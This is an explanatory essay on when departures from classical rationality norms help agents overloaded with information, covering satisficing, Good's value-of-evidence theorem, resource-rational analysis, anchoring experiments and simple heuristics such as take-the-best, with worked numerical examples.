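# When irrational-seeming behaviour helps agents with too much information, and how to test it

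## What makes behaviour look irrational, and when is an agent overloaded?

Rational choice theory is the part of economics, philosophy and statistics that sets out how an agent ought to form beliefs and choose between options. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Under the standard rules, an agent must use all its evidence, keep its preferences consistent and weigh every possible outcome by its probability. People and animals often break these rules, and many psychologists have treated the breaches as mistakes. Others, following the American social scientist Herbert Simon, argue that an agent with limited time and brainpower can do better by breaking some of the rules, especially when it has more information than it can handle.

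Choosing health insurance is an ordinary case. Medicare is the US government's insurance for people aged 65 and over, and many of its members get their benefits through private plans. The average member can choose from 28 such plans with drug cover for 2027, according to KFF's *The Average Medicare Beneficiary has 28 Medicare Advantage Prescription Drug Plan Options* (2026). Members have plenty of time to decide, from October 15 to December 7, according to MarketWatch's *Millions of Americans will have fewer options during Medicare open enrollment* (2026), but people may not use it. The Employee Benefit Research Institute (EBRI), an American non-profit, surveyed 2,001 adults under 65 with private insurance, a different group from Medicare's. About half had spent less than an hour choosing a plan, according to EBRI's *Most Spend Under an Hour Choosing a Plan* (2026). In the 2024 figures, from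 EBRI's *Plan Enrollees Highly Satisfied With Open Enrollment*, 10 to 12% took under five minutes.

Suppose a 70-year-old woman has ten minutes to choose among 28 health plans, and ten features of each plan matter to her. She has about two seconds to read each of the 280 facts, and no time left to weigh them. So she goes down the list and takes the first plan that costs under $40 a month, includes her doctor and covers her pills. She has ignored most of the facts, and she might well have chosen a different plan if the list had been in another order.

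Whether that makes her irrational depends partly on whom one asks. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) compared four fields and found that economists look for inconsistent preferences and failures to maximise expected utility, philosophers for unjustified or inconsistent beliefs and actions, and AI researchers for actions that miss the best expected outcome. Psychologists disagree about whether mental shortcuts count as irrational. Most of these standards rest on the classical norms of logic, probability theory and expected utility theory.

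### The classical norms

Transitivity is the rule that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. An agent can easily break it by accident. Suppose the woman chooses the plan with the higher quality rating when premiums differ by less than $10, and otherwise chooses the cheaper plan. Plan A costs $30 a month and has three stars, plan B costs $38 and has four, and plan C costs $46 and has five. She prefers B to A and C to B. But C costs $16 more than A, so she prefers A to C, which breaks the rule.

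The usual argument that rational preferences must be transitive is the money pump. If someone prefers plan B to plan A, C to B, and A to C, she will swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a small fee to get from C back to A. She ends up with her original plan and less money. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses arguments of this kind to defend the axioms of expected utility theory one by one. Showing that a real person has intransitive preferences is difficult. Much of the experimental evidence combines choices that people made at different times, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Someone who changes her mind between Monday and Tuesday has not contradicted herself, so such evidence does not establish that her preferences were intransitive at any one time.

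A second norm is that irrelevant options should not change a choice. If the woman would take A over B, then adding a plan D that she would never buy should not move her to B, unless she can learn something about A or B from D. D does not change what A and B cover, and if adding D could change her choice, an insurer could steer her by listing it.

Expected utility theory ranks options by the average value of their outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

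V(P) = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ)

The xᵢ are the possible outcomes of option P, the pᵢ are their probabilities, and u measures how much the agent values each outcome. Suppose a buyer has a 10% chance of a hospital stay. One health plan costs $1,000 a year plus $5,000 if she goes into hospital, and another costs $1,800 a year with hospital included, so the expected costs are $1,500 and $1,800. A buyer who values every dollar equally takes the first plan, but one who dreads a large bill can take the second without breaking any rule, because her u falls steeply for large losses.

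John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a reason to accept the formula in 1944, when they proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few simpler conditions already ranks options as if by such a sum. The preferences must be transitive and complete, where completeness means that the agent can compare any two options. They must also satisfy independence, which means that an agent who prefers P to Q also prefers a lottery for P to an otherwise identical lottery for Q. (This is not the norm about irrelevant options.) The last condition is a technical one about continuity. Not everyone finds all of these conditions equally compelling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats completeness as more of a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality.

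Bayes' rule fixes how far new evidence E should move a belief in a hypothesis H:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose the woman gets a test result that appears in 60% of people who later need a hospital stay and in 20% of those who do not. Her chance of a hospital stay rises from 10% to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18), which is 25%. The expected cost of the first plan is now $2,250, so even the buyer who values every dollar equally should switch. David Lewis gave the best-known reason for following the rule. Someone who plans to revise her beliefs any other way will accept a series of bets that each seem fair to her at the time but together lose her money whatever happens.

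In the 1940s, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap added the principle of total evidence, under which an agent should judge a hypothesis on all the evidence it has. Otherwise, a well-chosen selection can make almost any conclusion look good. The statistician I. J. Good later proved that more evidence never lowers the expected utility of an agent who follows Bayes' rule, if looking and thinking take no time or other resources. Expected utility here is as the agent itself calculates it, and the result holds because the agent can always look and then do what it would have done anyway. But the woman with ten minutes has to spend some of them looking and thinking.

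Leonard Savage, who helped build modern decision theory, also saw that it makes no allowance for the cost of thinking. In a 1967 passage that the Stanford entry reproduces, he imagined a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, that person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage suspected that the theory could not allow for this cost without running into paradox, but he could not prove it.

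### Simon's good-enough option

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon listed what the classical picture of rational choice demands of an agent. The agent must put a value on every possible outcome, rank all of them consistently, and know either what will follow from each action or how probable each result is. It must also foresee every possible consequence. Simon pointed to "a complete lack of evidence" that people do these computations in choices of any complexity, and suggested replacing them with procedures that an organism could actually carry out.

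The main simplification is for the agent to set an aspiration level, a threshold that separates satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones, and take the first option that meets it instead of looking for the best one. This is satisficing, although the word came a year later and "bounded rationality" a year after that. The woman with the 28 plans is satisficing with three aspiration levels, for price, her doctor and her pills. Simon allowed for this case by letting an option pass if it reaches the threshold on every count, so the agent never has to work out how many dollars a familiar doctor is worth.

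Simon's example was a house sale in which the seller regards $15,000 as acceptable and sells to the first buyer who offers more. A rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon pointed out that offers often come one at a time, so the seller may never get to compare the two. In that situation, using a threshold is the best strategy, and an appendix to the paper gives a formula for setting it. On any day, the seller should refuse anything below the price he can expect if the house stays unsold that day and he chooses well afterwards.

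Suppose a seller gets one offer each day, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and must sell by the third day. On day three he takes whatever comes, which is worth $15,000 on average, so on day two he should refuse anything below $15,000. That policy is worth $16,000 on average, since he has a one-in-three chance of $18,000 and otherwise gets the equivalent of $15,000. So on day one he should refuse anything below $16,000. To work this out, he needs to know the odds of every offer on every future day. Simon thought that real sellers start high, watch what comes in and adjust, "without ever making probability calculations". He suggested that aspirations rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. An agent may also respond to scarcity by widening its search.

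Chess shows how much search a shortcut can avoid. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. Simon took two middle-game positions, looked only for a line leading to a clearly won position, and had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each. Two positions are little evidence, and Simon called the estimate rough, but the shortcut would still avoid almost all of the search even if he had needed many times more variations. However, in an earlier draft for the RAND Corporation, Simon (1953) noted that an attacker who calculates incompletely may count a position as won when the opponent can defend it, and that a good defender looks for such errors.

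### What counts as overload

An agent is overloaded with information when it has more relevant information than it can process before it must act. Pernagallo and Torrisi, in *A theory of information overload applied to perfectly efficient financial markets*, use a similar definition from the 1970s, in which overload occurs when a system receives more input than it can process. Several different limits can cause overload.

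Time is the most obvious limit. Attention is another, since the woman can read only one plan properly at a time, and people who do several tasks at once do each of them worse. Memory matters because she may have forgotten the third plan by the time she reaches the twentieth. In 1956, George Miller estimated that people can hold about seven items in immediate memory, and later estimates are lower. Computation is the number of steps she can carry out, and comparing every pair among 28 plans would take 378 comparisons.

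The last limit is the precision of each judgment. In a 1949 experiment, Kaufman and colleagues flashed patterns of dots for a fifth of a second and asked people how many they had seen. People made no errors with up to five or six dots, but they were estimating when there were more than seven. An agent whose judgments are imprecise can make mistakes even with plenty of time.

An agent is overloaded when it has the facts it needs to choose well but can't work through them. The woman doesn't know which of the 28 plans would cost her least if she broke a hip, although the answer is in the documents. She also doesn't know whether she will break a hip next year, but that is ignorance, which new facts would cure and more reading would not. A rough test for overload is to give the agent more time or a faster computer, but no new facts, and see whether its choice improves. Overload also depends on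 the agent, so the same 28 plans might overload her but not her grandson with a spreadsheet.

So overload can occur even when all the information is free. Pernagallo and Torrisi prove a version of this for financial markets. If information keeps growing and investors' capacity does not, there is eventually more information than anyone can fully use. The theorem is not very surprising, since it assumes bounded capacity. It is useful mainly for correcting the idea that markets would use all information if it were free. Computers delay overload, but their capacity is also limited.

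### Three things "irrationality helps" can mean

Irrationality can also help an agent for reasons unrelated to overload. If everyone believes a man is rash enough to carry out a ruinous threat, he may get his way without carrying it out. He would still have this advantage if he had unlimited time and memory.

When an agent departs from the classical norms because of overload, people who say the departure helps may mean different things. Suppose the best plan on the list would save the woman $600 a year, and her shortcut finds one that saves $450.

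They may mean that the effort the shortcut saves is worth more than the accuracy it loses. Perhaps she could find the $600 plan with ten hours of work. If she values her time at $30 an hour, the search leaves her $300 better off, while the shortcut takes ten minutes and leaves her $445 better off. This is the idea behind resource rationality, the view that an agent should choose, from the strategies it can run, the one with the highest expected payoff after subtracting the cost of thinking.

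They may mean that the shortcut is worse than the ideal but still the best option she has. With ten minutes left, she cannot do ten hours of work. She could read the first three plans carefully and save perhaps $200, or use the shortcut and save $450, so the shortcut is better whatever her time is worth.

Or they may mean that the shortcut is more accurate, and would be even if thinking took no time or effort. Suppose she projects next year's costs in detail from last year's bills, and last year she had a bad fall. The projection carries the cost of the fall forward, so she buys the wrong plan despite her careful work. Researchers call it a less-is-more effect when extra information or computation lowers accuracy. This is the most surprising of the three possibilities, but it is consistent with Good's proof about free evidence, because the method that does worse with more information is fallible.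 An ideal agent would have known to give one unusual year little weight.

These claims can be distinguished using two benchmarks. The ideal benchmark is the performance of an agent without limits that follows the classical norms, which is $600 in the example. The feasible benchmark is the best performance open to an agent with the stated limits, which is $450 if nothing else she could do in ten minutes beats the shortcut. Simon made much the same distinction in 1955 between how an organism should behave given its limitations and how its behaviour looks "from the mountain-top of a more complete model". Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe a similar distinction in AI, where Stuart Russell separated perfect rationality, which means always maximising expected utility, from bounded optimality, which is roughly the best that a given machine can do in the time it has.

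With both yardsticks, we can split any shortfall into a part caused by the agent's limits and a part the agent could have avoided. Say a neighbour with the same ten minutes picks the plan whose logo he likes best and saves $100, which is $500 short of the ideal. His limits account for $150 of that, and the other $350 is an avoidable mistake. But the split depends on which limits we assume he has. If we also assume that he is impatient, has poor eyesight and hates reading tables, choosing by logo may turn out to be the best he could do. Anyone who defends a shortcut as the best feasible one therefore has to name the limits first, and find evidence for them other than the choice itself.

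## Why can thinking less pay when thinking is costly?

In 1967, I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers an ideal agent's expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs the proof and traces the idea to earlier work: an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's 1954 book on statistics. Most of the proof's premises can fail for an overloaded agent, so the proof is a good guide to when thinking less could help.

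### Good's theorem and its premises

The buyer who values every dollar equally picks the $1,000 plan with the $5,000 hospital charge if she has to choose before her test result arrives. Now suppose she can see the result first for free. It has a 24% chance of being positive, in which case she picks the $1,800 plan instead and saves an expected $450. If it is negative, her risk of a hospital stay falls to about 5% and she still picks the $1,000 plan. Seeing the result first therefore saves her 24% of $450, or $108, on average.

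Good's proof makes the same comparison for any number of acts and results. Let the Hᵢ be the hypotheses, the Eₖ the possible results of looking, and uᵢⱼ the utility of act j if Hᵢ is true. An agent that looks first can pick a different act for each result, so it finds the maximum for each Eₖ and then adds up. An agent that chooses now has to pick one act for all results, so it adds up and then finds the maximum:

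Σₖ maxⱼ [Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ] ≥ maxⱼ [Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ]

The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that picks an act for each result can pick the same one every time. The two sides are equal only if some act is best for every result.

Good also covered evidence that the agent already has, by treating consulting it as one more observation. But he required the cost to be negligible.

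Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* lists the proof's other assumptions. Looking must not change the events that the payoff depends on. The agent must choose the act with the highest expected utility, revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and know beforehand that it will do both. The first assumption usually holds under overload, since reading a brochure does not change what the plan covers. The others are doubtful, because an agent that can't finish the calculation can't be sure of choosing the best act or revising its beliefs correctly.

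The easiest failure to see comes from the cost of thinking. If the buyer's test result came as a dense report that took her four hours to understand, and her time is worth $30 an hour, she would spend $120 to save $108. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes Bayesian "lore" that every apparent exception to Good's principle involves a hidden cost like this one. Once that cost is counted, the agent just has to weigh it against the quality of the choice.

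But the theorem can also fail without any cost in the ordinary sense. Ahmed and Salow cite 1989 work by the economist John Geanakoplos, who traced failures of the theorem to agents who forget, think wishfully or take signals at face value. Someone who remembers the good news about a plan and forgets the bad might choose better without reading about the plan at all.

The agent in Ahmed and Salow's own example has none of these faults. A clock has one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings, and a person who glances at it can tell the position only to within one step. She can pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the position is odd, or the same for a ticket on even. Before she looks, each ticket has a 50% chance of winning, so she buys neither. Suppose the hand is at 53. After a glance she knows only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she buys the even ticket and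 loses. Wherever the hand points, she buys the wrong ticket, so looking always costs her 60 cents. The example works only if she can't reason back from what she has learned to where the hand must be. Philosophers disagree about whether she can, and Ahmed and Salow claim only that the answer isn't obvious.

### Subtracting the cost of thinking

Good proposed that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating, but he never made the idea mathematically precise. AI researchers had a practical reason to make it precise, because a program that acts in real time can't wait for every calculation to finish. Eric Horvitz worked on the problem from 1987. In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian published a full theory of bounded optimality. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better. Good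 had weighed single stretches of deliberation, but Russell and Subramanian compared whole programs, which a designer can do in advance so that the machine doesn't have to.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, applied this standard to people. Their formula for a single decision, in slightly simplified notation, is:

h* = argmax over h in H of { E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h] }

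H is the set of heuristics that this brain can run, and h* is the best of them. The cost depends on how long the heuristic takes, how much mental capacity it ties up, and what else the person could have done with that capacity. The formula simplifies a broader one, in which Lieder and Griffiths look for the best mind for a whole lifetime in a world that keeps changing while the mind deliberates. The simplification assumes that life divides into separate episodes. In a third version, the person also has limited information about the environment, and the best heuristic is the one that does best given that information.

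Whether the woman should take the shortcut can depend on how much her time is worth. At $30 an hour, the shortcut is clearly better than ten hours of work, but below about $15 an hour, she should do the work. Someone who knows only that she used the shortcut can't tell whether she was being sensible, so the most useful experiments are those in which the experimenter sets the costs.

### Deciding from one or two samples

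Suppose an agent must drive to the airport by the bridge or the tunnel. Given everything it knows about traffic, there is a 70% chance that the bridge is faster. It can't look up this probability, because its knowledge is spread over memories of many trips. It imagines one possible state of the traffic at a time, and likelier states come to mind more often. Each imagined state is a sample, and the agent takes the route that is faster in most of its samples.

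With one sample, the agent takes the bridge 70% of the time and is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. In general, if p is the chance that the better option is right and q is the chance that most samples favour it, the agent is right with probability qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). Three samples raise q to 0.784 and accuracy to about 0.614, and five raise accuracy to 0.635. An agent that knew the odds would always take the bridge and be right 70% of the time.

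Suppose a right answer earns $100 and a wrong one earns nothing. Before sampling costs, a random guess earns $50 on average, one sample earns $58, and three earn $61.36. Two are no better than one, since the agent has to guess when they disagree. One sample therefore beats guessing if a sample costs less than $8, and beats three if a sample costs more than $1.68. In that range, an agent that takes three samples is right more often than an agent that takes one, but earns less on average. If the agent can stop as soon as its first two samples agree, the range shrinks a little, and a single sample is best only when a sample costs between about $2.37 and $8.

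*One and Done* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) instead considers the time each sample takes. Suppose someone has 100 seconds, acting takes one second, and each correct choice pays $1. She can make 100 random guesses and earn about $50. If she takes a one-second sample before each choice, she can make only 50 choices, so she would have to get every one right to earn the same $50. Sampling becomes worthwhile as it gets quicker compared with acting. In the bridge example, with no penalty for errors, one sample is best when acting takes between 6.25 and 33.5 times as long as sampling.

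An agent that has to sample doesn't know p in advance, so Vul and colleagues averaged over all values of p from 0.5 to 1. On average, an agent is right 67% of the time with one sample, 70% with three, and 75% if it knows p exactly. When an error loses as much as a right answer gains, they found that one sample is best as long as acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling. With no penalty for errors, the best strategies use no more than one sample, on average, as long as acting takes less than 25 times as long as sampling. The best number of samples rises with the number of options, but one is often still best with 32 options.

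This result is about long runs of similar decisions, in which the agent uses time saved on one choice to make the next. It applies much better to someone sorting parcels than to the woman choosing health insurance, who does so once a year. If she finishes early, she gets some free time but has no second insurance choice to use it on.

There is some evidence that people decide from only a few samples. When people are asked how long a cake will bake in total if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes, their median answer is close to the Bayesian ideal. But their individual answers are spread out much like real baking times, as if each person had thought of one or two cakes. When people bet repeatedly on two options, one of which pays more often, many choose each option about as often as it pays. Psychologists call this probability matching, and an agent that took one sample per bet would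 do the same.

If people take few samples because sampling takes time and effort, they should take more when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues checked this in 25 earlier studies of probability matching. For each study, they calculated how much people could gain by always choosing the better option, and estimated from people's choices how many samples they took. The two were correlated at 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). That is encouraging, but the studies differed in many other ways, and both quantities were calculated partly from the same payoff probabilities, which could have produced some of the correlation.

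### Anchoring as adjustment stopped early

In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. Then they asked for an exact estimate. People who had seen a high number gave higher estimates, although the wheel had nothing to do with Africa. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they have just seen, the anchor, and adjust away from it too little.

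Stopping early can be the right thing to do if each adjustment takes time. Suppose someone starts 20 minutes away from the right answer, and each adjustment removes a quarter of the remaining error. She loses 10 points for every minute of error and 15 points for every adjustment. The first adjustment gains 50 points and the fifth still gains about 16, but the sixth would gain only 12, so she should stop after five, still almost five minutes short. If she lost 30 points for each adjustment, she should stop after two, more than 11 minutes short. In both cases, her error is on the anchor's side. Falk Lieder and his co-workers' model is more complicated, with random steps that sometimes go the wrong way, but it also predicts that people should adjust less when time is more valuable, and more when errors are more serious.

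Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested both predictions on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants saw when a bus had left on ten previous days, then predicted when a passenger who arrived at a given time would depart. Each prediction could earn up to 100 points. Participants lost either nothing or 30 points per second, and either nothing or 10 points per unit of error. Each participant made 20 predictions under each of the four combinations. In the first experiment, which kept 24 of its 30 recruits, participants were given no anchor. In the second, which kept 43 of 60, participants first had to say whether the passenger would leave before or after a particular time.

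Lieder and colleagues estimated how far people moved from their starting point towards the actual departure time, where 100% would mean no bias at all:

| Condition | People used their own anchor | Experimenters supplied the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| No cost for time or errors | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Costly errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Costly time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Costly time and errors | 42.5% | 32.0% |

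Both predictions held in both experiments. Charging for time cut the average adjustment from 50.7% to 31.0% in the first experiment and from 37.2% to 28.2% in the second. Charging for errors raised it from 31.6% to 50.1% in the first. Lieder and colleagues report a rise from 31.2% to 34.2% in the text for the second experiment, but the four conditions in their table imply a rise from about 27% to 38%. Giving participants a later anchor also raised the average predicted delay from 10.0 to 12.1 minutes.

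The percentages overstate the bias because the actual departure times were random draws, so even a perfect forecaster would have guessed too late for the early buses and too early for the late ones. This does not explain the differences between conditions, since the buses were no harder to predict when time was expensive. But as Lieder and colleagues note, each cost had only two levels, so the experiments can't show whether people adjust by degrees or just switch between a quick way of answering and a careful one.

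It is less clear that the same trade-off explains anchoring in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, argue that the bus task is so unlike the usual experiments that it may not measure anchoring. They found no effect of time pressure on anchoring in any of their four preregistered studies, which had 898 participants in total.

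In the first study, 180 people estimated the lengths of 30 rivers after seeing hints that were half or twice the true length. The hints had a large effect, shifting estimates by an average of 1,567 km. The effect was no stronger for people who had two minutes for the whole list. But most of them got through only 12 to 17 rivers and spent about as long on each as people with no limit, so they may not have thought any less about each one. The other three studies avoided this problem by limiting the time for each question. Two of them found weak or no anchoring in the first place. The fourth study is the strongest evidence against the theory, because it used classic anchoring questions and found the usual bias but no effect of time.

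None of the four studies paid people for accuracy, so none tested the part of the theory about the cost of errors. Other evidence on adjustment is mixed. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, tried to replicate the best-known earlier evidence for adjustment and found that keeping people's minds busy made no difference to the bias. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, tracked people's eyes and concluded that they do adjust too little. They also found a second process, selective accessibility, in which an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. The bus experiments are good evidence that people trade accuracy for time when they pay for both, but they don't establish why a random number moves people's estimates.

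### When the ideal answer is out of reach

The woman could find her best plan with ten hours of work, but some other problems would take longer than anyone has. Vul and colleagues point out that six variables can cause one another in more than three million ways. A person who considered one possibility per second would need over a month without sleep to get through them all. A seventh variable would raise the total to more than a billion and the time to 36 years. In the formula, H includes demanding methods with a large cost attached, which high enough stakes can make worthwhile, but it excludes any method that the agent could never finish, however high the stakes.

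A large number of cases doesn't by itself prove that a problem is this hard, since a clever method might avoid checking them all. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, asked whether any such method could exist for Bayesian decisions in general. Liu's agent knows how signals are produced but isn't told how likely each signal is in each state of the world. For example, an investor may know how a company's accounts, managers and auditors produce its annual report, but not how often a failing company would produce exactly this report. To use Bayes' rule, the investor has to work that out.

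Liu calls a method tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Under a standard but unproved assumption in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, Liu proved that no tractable method always finds the best action unless one action is best in every state, which makes the signal irrelevant. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true for more than half of the ways to set its variables to true or false. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ ways. Liu constructed a signal for which the best action depends on the answer, so any method that always chose correctly would also solve this counting problem, which theorists believe to be intractable. The proof needs only two possible signals, so working out what a signal means can be hard even when there are few signals.

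Settling for a nearly ideal answer does not make the problem much easier. Suppose that taking an umbrella without checking the forecast guarantees at least 80% of the best possible payoff whatever the weather, and no other fixed choice guarantees as much. Liu proved that no tractable deterministic method can guarantee 81% after every possible forecast, if forecasts can come from any process. Even a method that only has to do well on most signals can't, in general, be sure of improving on a fixed choice. It can if the number of possible signals is limited, because the agent can then simulate the process many times, see which states usually go with the signal it received, and act on that. This is like the airport driver's sampling, but it generally takes far more than one sample.

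These results are about the worst case, and many everyday problems are much easier. They are also not a reason to prefer simple heuristics in particular, since no heuristic can do well on every problem either. To work, a shortcut has to rely on something particular about the problems its user meets.

### Learning how much to think

Following the resource-rational formula itself takes thought. To choose between the ten-minute shortcut and the ten-hour search, the woman would have to estimate how much each would save her, then decide how long to spend on that estimate, and so on without end. This regress raises a philosophical question about what rationality can require of anyone, but an agent first needs a practical way to stop.

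Lieder and Griffiths reply that people never solve the formula. People have mostly acquired good heuristics already, through evolution, childhood development and experience, so they can usually just apply one when they face a decision. Lieder and Griffiths contrast this with the economist George Stigler's 1961 theory of search, in which the shopper has to work out how many shops to visit. Because experience is also limited, they don't expect the result to be perfect, and they allow that people may need "heuristics for choosing heuristics".

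One way to choose a method is to remember how well each has worked. Suppose a clerk checks insurance claims, and each minute of her time is worth 50 cents. Skimming a file takes two minutes and gets the answer right 85% of the time, while reading it in full takes ten minutes and gets it right 95% of the time. If a right answer is worth $20, skimming earns $16 on average ($17 minus $1 for her time) and reading earns $14 ($19 minus $5). If a right answer is worth $100, skimming earns $84 and reading earns $90. The clerk can learn to skim small claims and read large ones without doing these sums, by trying both methods and noticing the results. After that, she can choose a method almost at once.

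Lieder (2018), in *Beyond bounded rationality*, developed a theory in which people learn to predict how accurate and how slow each heuristic will be on a given problem, and choose the one with the best balance of speed and accuracy. In Lieder's experiments, people gradually used their time better as they gained experience, but did not reach the optimum. On choices among several gambles, Lieder compared people with heuristics that a computer had derived for the task, and estimated that they were at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been.

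This kind of learning requires many similar decisions and feedback on each one. The clerk has both if someone checks her work. The woman chooses a health plan once a year, and she finds out what her plan cost her but not what she would have paid under the other 27. She could use a poor shortcut for ten years and have little reason to suspect that it was poor.

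## Can ignoring information make judgments more accurate?

Thinking less can help because thinking takes time and effort, but a less-is-more effect would occur even if thinking took neither. Gigerenzer and Brighton, in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), argued that heuristics, decision rules that ignore some of the available information or computation, can produce such effects. When this happens, they wrote, "minds would not gain anything from relying on complex strategies". This seems to conflict with Good's theorem. Much of the evidence for less-is-more effects comes from comparisons of simple rules with statistical methods.

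### Tallying and take-the-best

Suppose someone has to guess which of two American cities has more homeless people per head, and can look up six facts about each city. Psychologists call such facts cues, meaning information that helps to predict something else. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) gives the cues for four cities from a set of 50, with each cue coded 1 if it points to more homelessness and 0 if it points to less.

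| Cue | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Few vacant homes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warm climate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Homeless people per million* | *10,526* | *6,618* | *5,024* | *2,671* |

Tallying means counting each city's 1s and picking the city with more of them. Los Angeles has six, New York five, Chicago four and New Orleans three. Tallying gets five of the six pairs right, but wrongly puts New York above Chicago.

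Take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein introduced in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996), bases each decision on a single cue. It has three rules:

1. Search rule: look at the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. Stopping rule: stop at the first cue on which the two cities differ.
3. Decision rule: pick the city that has a 1 on that cue.

Someone using take-the-best to compare Chicago with New Orleans would start with rent control, which neither city has. She would then check vacant homes, where Chicago has a 1 and New Orleans a 0, and correctly pick Chicago without looking at the other four cues. For Chicago and New York, she would stop at rent control and wrongly pick New York. Los Angeles and New York differ only on the last cue, so she would have to check all six. If no cue separated two cities, she would guess. Take-the-best also gets five of the six pairs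 right.

The validity of a cue is how often it is right when it separates two objects:

v = R / (R + W)

R is the number of pairs in which the cue points to the correct object, and W is the number in which it points to the wrong one. Rent control separates four of the six pairs and points to the correct city in three of them, so its validity here is 0.75. Among all 50 cities its validity is 0.90, the highest of the six cues. Public housing points to the correct city in all four pairs that it separates, so its validity here is 1, but among all 50 cities it has the lowest validity of the six cues. Anyone who had seen only these four cities would put the cues in the wrong order. Small samples can mislead more elaborate methods even more.

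### The contest on 20 data sets

The usual way to combine many cues is multiple regression, which chooses a weight for each cue so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the known answers. The weights also account for overlap between cues. If poverty and unemployment usually go together, for example, regression avoids counting them as two separate reasons.

In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared regression with simple heuristics on 20 sets of real data. The sets had 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues, and the tasks included predicting house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school drop-out rates. The researchers set the regression weights and the order of the cues using a random half of the objects, then tested every method on pairs from the other half. They also tried minimalist, a version of take-the-best that goes through the cues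 in random order. In the table, fitting means accuracy on the first half and prediction means accuracy on the second.

| Method | Average cues used | Fitting | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the best method at fitting but came third at prediction, where take-the-best beat it by three points while using less than a third of the cues. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked audiences of decision theorists to guess the result, experienced ones expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 points worse than regression. In some data sets the gap was larger than average. According to Collins, in *Gerd Gigerenzer's Gut Feelings*, regression's accuracy on school drop-out rates fell from 72% in fitting to 54% in prediction, which is little better than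 tossing a coin, while take-the-best fell only from 65% to 60%.

Regression may have been a weak comparison. On the same 20 problems, Laura Martignon and Kathryn Laskey ran a Bayesian network, a program that estimates which cues depend on one another and that needed days of computing time. The network used more information than take-the-best and was more accurate, but only by at most three percentage points on average, as Gigerenzer and colleagues report. A simpler Bayesian method that treats the cues as independent fell between the two in accuracy.

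Brighton and Gigerenzer, in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (2012), compared take-the-best with three standard machine-learning methods on four of the 20 data sets. Take-the-best did better at most sample sizes, but they add that no method is likely to be best everywhere.

### Bias and variance

Regression predicts poorly from small samples because its weights depend too much on which examples the sample happens to include. Suppose two clinic managers, Ana and Ben, have to predict how many patients will come next Monday. The true average is 100, but a typical Monday differs from it by about 30 (a variance of 900). Ana has records for only one Monday, so she predicts that Monday's number. Ben ignores the records and always predicts 110, the average for similar clinics.

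Statisticians split the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the truth and a method's average prediction across all possible samples. Variance measures how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict. Ana's method has no bias, because the Monday she saw is as likely to be too high as too low. But its variance is 900, and adding noise of 900 gives a total error of 1,800. Ben's method has a bias of 10 and no variance, so its total error is 10² + 0 + 900 = 1,000.

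Ben does better by ignoring a relevant fact. But if Ana had records for 25 Mondays and predicted their average, her variance would fall to 36 and her total error to 936, which is lower than Ben's. With nine Mondays, their total errors would be equal.

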